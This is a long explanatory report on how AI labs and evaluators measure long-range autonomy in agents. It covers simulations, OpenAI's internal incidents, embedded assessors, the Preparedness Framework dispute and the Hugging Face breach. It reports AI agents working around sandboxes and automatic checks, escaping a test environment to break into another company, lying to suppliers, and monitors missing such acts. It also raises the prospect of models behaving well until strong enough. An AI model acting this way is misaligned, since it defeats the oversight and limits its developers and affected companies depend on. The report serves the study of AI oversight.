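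Models that behaved well in some tests have also misbehaved in other simulations. Astra never attacked the infrastructure around OpenAI's hacking exercises, but in September AISI found that, in a new set of simulations, it made unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the long tests add to short tasks

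Long simulations can reveal failures that short tasks would not. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived can still answer every question about stock control correctly. The mistake matters only if the agent tries to sell the missing goods and can't work out what went wrong. An hour-long test also can't reveal whether an agent would break an agreement and hide this for a week.

But a long run can consist mostly of steps that don't depend on each other. In the vending business, a bad order costs a few dollars, and the agent can correct it the next day. This probably explains why GPT-5.3-Codex could manage a business for a simulated year but couldn't solve any challenges in CyScenarioBench. Vending-Bench mainly measures whether an agent can keep pursuing its goal, while the ranges test its ability to complete a chain of dependent steps. A severe attack that lasted for weeks would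 require both abilities, and no published test combines them at that length.

The tests also cover adaptation better than most replication tests do. The agent has to find a new supplier when one goes out of business, or change its approach when a connection fails during an attack. But the designers chose these obstacles in advance and knew that a solution existed.

### Deceiving people and facing defenders

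None of these tests measures social engineering properly. Opus 5 and Fable 5 lied to suppliers, but the suppliers were simulated, so the lies are evidence that the models are willing to deceive and much weaker evidence that they could deceive a wary person. In Project Vend, where the people were real, they did most of the manipulating, and the agent was their target. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents posted items for sale, haggled and closed deals for employees, with no human intervention once trading began. One of the four runs led to exchanges of real goods. But the agents were negotiating with one another, on behalf of people who had agreed to take part.

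The other large gap in these tests is active opposition. AISI's ranges have no defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. The rivals in Vending-Bench Arena respond to an agent's moves, which makes them better opponents than an automatic alarm, but they compete for sales and cannot shut the agent down.

Irregular's shorter exercises give some idea of how models might fare against defences. Between February and September 2026, average success rose from 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 72% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. Average success in evading detection and other defensive controls barely changed, going from 53% to 52%, and the models in between scored about the same. Astra never solved two of the challenges, and both must have been in evasion because it succeeded every time in the other two areas.

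The pattern suggests that models have improved much faster at attacking than at staying hidden, but the set of exercises is small, and a few impossible ones could hold every model's score near 50%. AISI plans to test this more realistically, in ranges with active monitoring and responses to attacks in progress.

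## What does real use show that tests miss?

A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. In 2026, OpenAI let staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had announced in May that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in a plane. During limited, monitored use, the model did unwanted things that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, changed the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The account it published on July 20 has few numbers, but its examples are informative.

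### An agent that kept trying

In one example, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox should have blocked the submission. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one kept trying for an hour until it found a way through.

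Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly closed the submission. But other entrants had already seen it, so OpenAI couldn't take the idea back. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The block on outside access should have settled which of the model's two conflicting instructions applied, though a charitable reader might call this a misunderstanding. The earlier models may well have had the same inclination to submit publicly, but they lacked the persistence to act on it, so a test of their behaviour would have found nothing wrong. A bad tendency can therefore go undetected until a more capable model acts on it.

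In another case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to get them. When an automatic check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check through steps that could each look acceptable. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get past the check. Anyone reading along would have understood what it was doing, but the check evaluated only one action at a time.

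### Why test runs should resemble real ones

OpenAI concluded that tests should reflect the kinds and lengths of runs that happen in real use. Length matters partly because its models retained instructions less well on long runs. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of a rule in each hour of work (an invented figure). It would still retain the rule at the end of 99% of one-hour tests, but at the end of only 67% of 40-hour runs.

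Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay aligned through longer runs. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of the misbehaviour came from forgetting instructions rather than from a settled aim. Better memory wouldn't have helped with the private solutions, however, because the model deliberately avoided the check.

The contest also shows how hard it is to design the right kind of test. It evaluated research skill, and the safety failure came from an unplanned clash between two sets of instructions. A test designer would have had to think of that clash in advance, but such clashes happen all the time in ordinary work.

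A test also has to cover the agent's whole trajectory, which OpenAI's new monitor is meant to evaluate while the agent is still working. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI used the failures it had observed to write adversarial tests, which put a model in situations where it is likely to misbehave. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Most proxy evaluations lack evidence that a better score means better behaviour outside the test. But OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

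A test based on an incident also loses some of its value once the developer trains against it. The model may then do well because it has learned to handle that particular situation. A developer could guard against this by using some incidents only for testing, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

To test its new safeguards, OpenAI also reconstructed a small set of cases from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

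A replay may not repeat the original behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a model misbehaves in 40% of replays and the developer replays ten situations once each, the monitor will have only about four chances to catch misbehaviour. Replaying each situation 50 times would give a much better estimate of how often the monitor catches it, but would take a lot of computing if the original run lasted for days.

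The "low severity" label also calls for some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it issued an order that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the order timed out. In another, it noticed that something it had been using had disappeared, and it went looking through other machines without a good reason. It tried to get into some that belonged to other employees but failed. The monitor missed both cases, and they ended harmlessly because the model's attempts failed.

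OpenAI has also used replay to look for problems before a release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which a new model responds to past conversations, with measures to protect users' privacy. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after launch. The method also made the models less likely to identify the exchange as a test. For coding agents, it simulates tool responses so that the agent doesn't act on live systems.

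This probably works better for short conversations than for long runs. If a new model issues a different command than the recorded one at step 5, the record of step 6 no longer applies, and the simulator has to invent the result. After a thousand steps, most of what the agent sees could be invented.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Incidents are rare by design, so developers also need to know what ordinary use looks like. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted about 45 seconds or less before it finished, asked something or was interrupted by the user. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That 45-minute threshold had nearly doubled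 in three months, but it then fell somewhat.

The increase was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Users may have been learning to trust the agent, or attempting bigger projects. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

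A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. An agent can therefore contribute to a project for months while rarely working alone for an hour. Such data provides much evidence about one-minute runs but very little about the day-long runs in which OpenAI's model got into trouble. Both sets of figures also predate the strongest agents of late 2026.

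People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every action. This is plausible, although they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

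Much of the oversight came from the agent itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and asked for approval before acting in 11%. As Anthropic points out, it may not have stopped at the right moments. Anyone who relies on these pauses is relying on the agent's tendency to stop, and that tendency changed in OpenAI's long-running model.

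About 73% of the actions taken by customers' agents appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a million. People were less involved in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%). Claude made these classifications and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions involving a person are probably lower.

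A more basic limitation is that Anthropic had no reliable way to connect a customer's separate requests into one session, so it had to judge each action in isolation. A run like the one in which OpenAI's model sought private solutions could appear in such data as a series of unremarkable steps.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside researchers traditionally saw even less than this, because companies gave them a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that testing the final version couldn't have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose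 much earlier in development.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which the company said was meant to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

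The terms of an earlier review were much tighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have blocked their review, but it didn't block or redact any of it.

Redactions can still remove a lot of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several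 plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. One reason to trust it is that METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on the same day about whether Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower, and each has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the assignments, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

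| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it; six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential details redacted; remarks by employees only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
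| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | A report with redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that tests and monitors missed | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

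METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to examining what the company's tests miss. Transluce's restriction would matter most for long-range autonomy, because the model that caused the trouble in the first half of 2026 was internal. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

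NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but judged that it falls short of the promise. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of Slack access seems a serious gap, because employees who notice an agent behaving oddly will probably tell one another before anybody writes a report.

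*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about a model's tendencies, which customers might want to know before they leave an agent running over a weekend.

### Learning only after a failure

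The drawback of learning from real use is that the failure has to happen first. OpenAI could close a contest entry, but it couldn't have recalled a model that had copied itself onto other people's servers. If the harm can't be undone, a better test for the next model does little to make up for it.

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should begin with limited, monitored use, keep the ability to pause it, and expand access only after fixing the problems it finds. This approach relies on early failures being small. Keeping a model inside the company exposes fewer people to it, but Apollo's argument about internal use implies that its failures could still be large.

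The approach also relies on mild failures coming before serious ones. They probably do when the problem is stubborn persistence. A model that gets past a barrier to enter a contest shows the same habit that could do real damage elsewhere, and its developer has a chance to correct it. But there would be no such warning from a model that deliberately behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed, a possibility that Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind concedes. A small trial is also likely to miss a failure that happens once in several thousand runs. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access, which is encouraging about persistence but is little evidence against deliberate deception or rare failures.

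Developers can use replay and simulation to do some of their learning before a release, since one model's failure can become a test for the next. Such tests could also help other companies learn from the failure without repeating it. OpenAI published its examples partly to help the rest of the field prepare, but its account doesn't include the tests it built from them.

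## What happened when a release depended on this measurement?

Months before OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it had to judge whether a different model had long-range autonomy, and it had no reliable test. It released that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI admitted in the system card that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on misalignment. But it held that the framework didn't require the misalignment safeguards, because it had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy.

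OpenAI had anticipated the High rating. In December 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' success on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI had noticed the gains particularly as models became able to work alone for longer. The company was already planning as though each new model could reach High, so it had about eight weeks to check what its own rules would require.

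### The disputed rule

Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage in the framework | What it covers | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed for High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment, to the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment" | Not mentioned |
| Risks listed for High cybersecurity | A model that gets past sandboxes or monitors could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks | The risk arises "in conjunction with" it |
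| Potential response for the Research Category | A misalignment safeguards report, if the model is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category | The response is for models that have it |
| Evidence for a misalignment safeguards report | A claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously | Evaluations must show that the model lacks it |

OpenAI reads the first passage in light of the second. In a note in the system card, it said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous and could imply that every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

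There is a reasonable case for this. Safeguards are meant to address risks, and the only risk in the High cybersecurity entry that involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy. The framework's instructions for choosing safeguards also start with how a harm could plausibly occur. OpenAI lists no safeguards against misalignment for High capability in biology or self-improvement, which suggests it added them in cybersecurity because of this particular risk.

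The critics' reading is simpler. The first passage begins with the word "require" and doesn't mention autonomy. It is limited to large-scale internal deployment, and the item above it restricts the safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so whoever wrote the list could evidently have added a limit based on autonomy too.

OpenAI's reading also makes the first passage largely redundant. If the safeguards are necessary only for a model with both abilities, the third passage, which proposes a response for the Research Category, already covers that model. On the critics' reading, neither passage is redundant, because the first covers any model with High cyber capability in large-scale internal use, and the third extends similar protection to autonomous models that are High in some other area. OpenAI could answer that the third passage is only a "potential response", so OpenAI needed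 the first to make the rule firm.

The critics seem to have the better argument about the text, but OpenAI's account of what it intended is still plausible, since companies often write rules that are broader or narrower than they meant.

### What to do when nobody can measure it

Autonomy would have mattered on either reading. If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI could have argued in its safeguards report that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to act autonomously. The evidence OpenAI lists for that argument is an evaluation of long-range autonomy, but according to the system card, OpenAI did not have robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

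The two readings therefore differ in practice when the ability can't be measured. On OpenAI's reading, the company can go without the safeguards until it has evidence of long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, it needs them until it has evidence that the ability is absent or can show in some other way that the model is safe.

OpenAI was more cautious about the cybersecurity rating itself, applying the safeguards against misuse if it couldn't rule out High. If it had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was High in cybersecurity and a 20% chance that it had long-range autonomy (both figures are invented), OpenAI would have acted as though the model was High in cybersecurity but lacked long-range autonomy.

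It's uncertain whether OpenAI could have written an adequate misalignment report in February. Besides arguing that a model lacks autonomy, a company can argue under the framework that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that people can oversee it effectively, or that the system around it prevents harm. The argument or arguments it makes must cover every plausible path to severe harm.

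OpenAI had some evidence for several of them. It had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, and by the time of the release it monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard scaffolds. The results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research also found only a little deception. But the monitors checked the model's work only afterwards, so they could not have stopped it from doing harm or undermining other safeguards. The sandbox for Codex blocked network access by default, but users could approve commands that ran outside it. OpenAI might have made a convincing argument from this evidence in a careful report, but it did not publish one.

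### The complaint under California's law

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law, which took effect in January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. It leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the company, so the allegation depended on what OpenAI had promised in its framework. The two readings of the list had become a possible legal question.

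Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

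The point about the predecessor is weaker than it looks, because a model can lead every benchmark and still be unable to run a whole cyberattack if the benchmarks are easy or its competitors are weak. The point about timing is much stronger, because OpenAI published its clarification in the document that announced the release, when it already had an interest in the answer. If it had amended the framework in January, people might have objected to the amendment, but they could hardly have accused it of breaking the rule.

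Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me." He criticised OpenAI for neither admitting that it had departed from its plan nor updating the plan first.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

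A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, depending on how serious it was and how long it lasted. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, no regulator had announced a finding on the allegation.

### What the proxies were

In the system card, OpenAI names only one proxy, TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. OpenAI gives it as an example, so there were presumably others. The card doesn't report the model's score or what score would have counted as a sign of long-range autonomy.

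Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex was far below the level that worried OpenAI or just short of it. They also can't check the internal experts' judgement, because OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning. Expert judgement is a sensible supplement to poor tests, but these experts worked for a company that was about to release the model, and the decision depended more on their judgement because the tests were inconclusive.

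TerminalBench also seems a poor match for the ability in question. It tests whether an agent can complete technical tasks without help, but an agent trying to copy itself out of OpenAI would also have to avoid alarms and cope with people trying to stop it. A low score would have been fairly reassuring, because an agent that can't do ordinary technical work is unlikely to manage a secret operation, but a high score would have left open whether the agent could escape.

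### Did the system card contradict itself?

The card also contains evidence of growing autonomy. OpenAI concluded from the cyber range results that GPT-5.3-Codex had "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours and still find new results after 50 million or more tokens.

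These findings don't contradict OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy needed for a model to escape or sabotage research, because a model can improve a great deal and still lack that autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench. It did very well on Apollo's sabotage tests, but those were short and didn't test whether it could hide its actions from people monitoring it.

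In the same card, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations from start to finish at the High level. A model that did this against a reasonably well-defended target would be carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, which is the framework's example of long-range autonomy. It is therefore difficult to see how OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy.

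OpenAI could reply, probably correctly, that escaping from the company or sabotaging its research for months takes more autonomy than an ordinary cyberattack. The card does refer to the autonomy "that such a scenario would require". But this standard is higher than the framework's definition, and OpenAI hasn't said how much autonomy would meet it.

### A new document for the law

In May, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

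This probably makes a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring. The Preparedness Framework ties particular safeguards to particular capability levels, but in the newer document OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations and says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Sustained autonomy appears in the tiers for loss of control, which are mostly exploratory. A critic would have to show that OpenAI's judgement of the risk was wrong or dishonest, because the newer document has no list of specific requirements to point to.

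The newer document also covers only the risks from internal use that result from a model getting around oversight. This kind of risk was at issue in February, and it became real in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

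OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol played a smaller part, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not responsible. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

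Johnston connected this to the earlier dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI had told the public in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model behind the July break-in clearly had it, and he asked what had happened to the safeguards. Nolan also thought that working independently for days seemed to meet the standard.

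This is much better evidence of long-range autonomy than any of the proxies. The models worked for days against a real company, adjusted when they met obstacles, and went far beyond their assigned task. The reduced safeguards don't weaken this evidence, because long-range autonomy is a capability and safeguards only affect whether a model uses it.

Two reasons for caution remain. First, many agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so the incident doesn't show that one agent could have done it all. OpenAI's definition may not count a group of agents running the same model, though it probably should if the concern is harm, since someone who can run one copy can usually run many. Second, breaking into one company is far from severe harm as OpenAI defines it. But the definition of long-range autonomy only requires that the model could carry out a High threat model, and finding and exploiting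 useful flaws is one way to reach High in cybersecurity.

The incident shows what can go wrong when a company assumes that an ability it can't measure is absent. The monitoring that OpenAI used on many of its other internal runs was off during these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The incident can't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, and it has no bearing on what the framework's wording means.

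Even on the critics' reading, the framework might not have required that monitoring, because the disputed item covers large-scale internal deployment and OpenAI could have said that a test isn't a deployment. Exempting tests would offer little protection if a model can do as much damage during a test as while helping staff with their work.

### What the authorities did

On August 4, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter accusing it of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* gives the number of states as 15. The letter contained demands and allegations, but it was not a finding that OpenAI had broken any law.

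California's SB 53 was of little use because the incident fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to reveal it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

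In February, SB 53 at least gave critics a way to challenge how OpenAI interpreted its own safety rules before anyone was harmed. It helped them less in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

### Had the models already reached Critical?

Several experts thought the July incident had also crossed a higher threshold. Calvin told Nolan that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

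Johnston also saw grounds for OpenAI to disagree. One version of the threshold requires exploiting flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have included the most severe kinds. Under the other version, people could argue about whether the attack was novel and whether the target was hardened.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. It pointed to its continuing review and promised a technical report, which it published in August. It later named Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had played no part in the incident, which implies that OpenAI had not designated either of the models involved as Critical.

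### A Critical model under the old rules

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, it said it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

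OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. It now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It extended the rule to all tool use by Astra, including ordinary work inside the company.

This rule avoids the problem that caused the February dispute. To apply it, OpenAI only has to decide whether a new model is at least as capable as one it already has, which is much easier than deciding whether the model could carry out a cyberattack alone. The rule also covers tests, where the July failure happened. Its main weakness is that a less capable model might still be dangerous in a group or with a better scaffold.

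OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that it considered Astra Critical. It released the model two days later with stronger protections against misuse and against the model taking unauthorised actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The designation raised another question about the framework's wording. For a model with Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but this model reached it before the update.

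OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, did smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back larger training runs for future versions. It restarted the largest of these runs on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Whether this counts as halting development depends on whether smaller-scale training is "further development", and on whether the new requirements amount to a Critical standard. Readers can't settle the second question from the published framework, because it describes safeguards only for the High standard.

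OpenAI treated misalignment more cautiously than it had in February. It considered unauthorised actions by Astra a separate route to severe harm, both inside the company and after release. It said the internal safeguards were needed because of the combination of autonomy and cyber capability. This is consistent with its February reading, except that this time it judged that the model had both.

OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that Astra could act autonomously, but it did not say what level of performance separates the two. The decision about Astra is easy to accept, given how long the model can work alone and the systems it can break into. The missing threshold will matter more for a model that falls between them.

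### The revision that has not appeared

In February, OpenAI promised that future versions of the framework would make the "in conjunction with" condition explicit. In August, it promised a wider revision that would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. As of early December, it had published neither. Version 2 remained in force, so the disputed list was unchanged and long-range autonomy was still a Research Category.

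OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, is the closest thing to a preview of the new framework. It organises safeguards by stage. Models stay in sandboxes during research. When staff start to use them, OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. If the new framework is also organised by stage, some safeguards might apply to every model at a given stage, whatever its autonomy. OpenAI has not said whether the framework will be organised this way, or whether long-range autonomy will become a Tracked Category.
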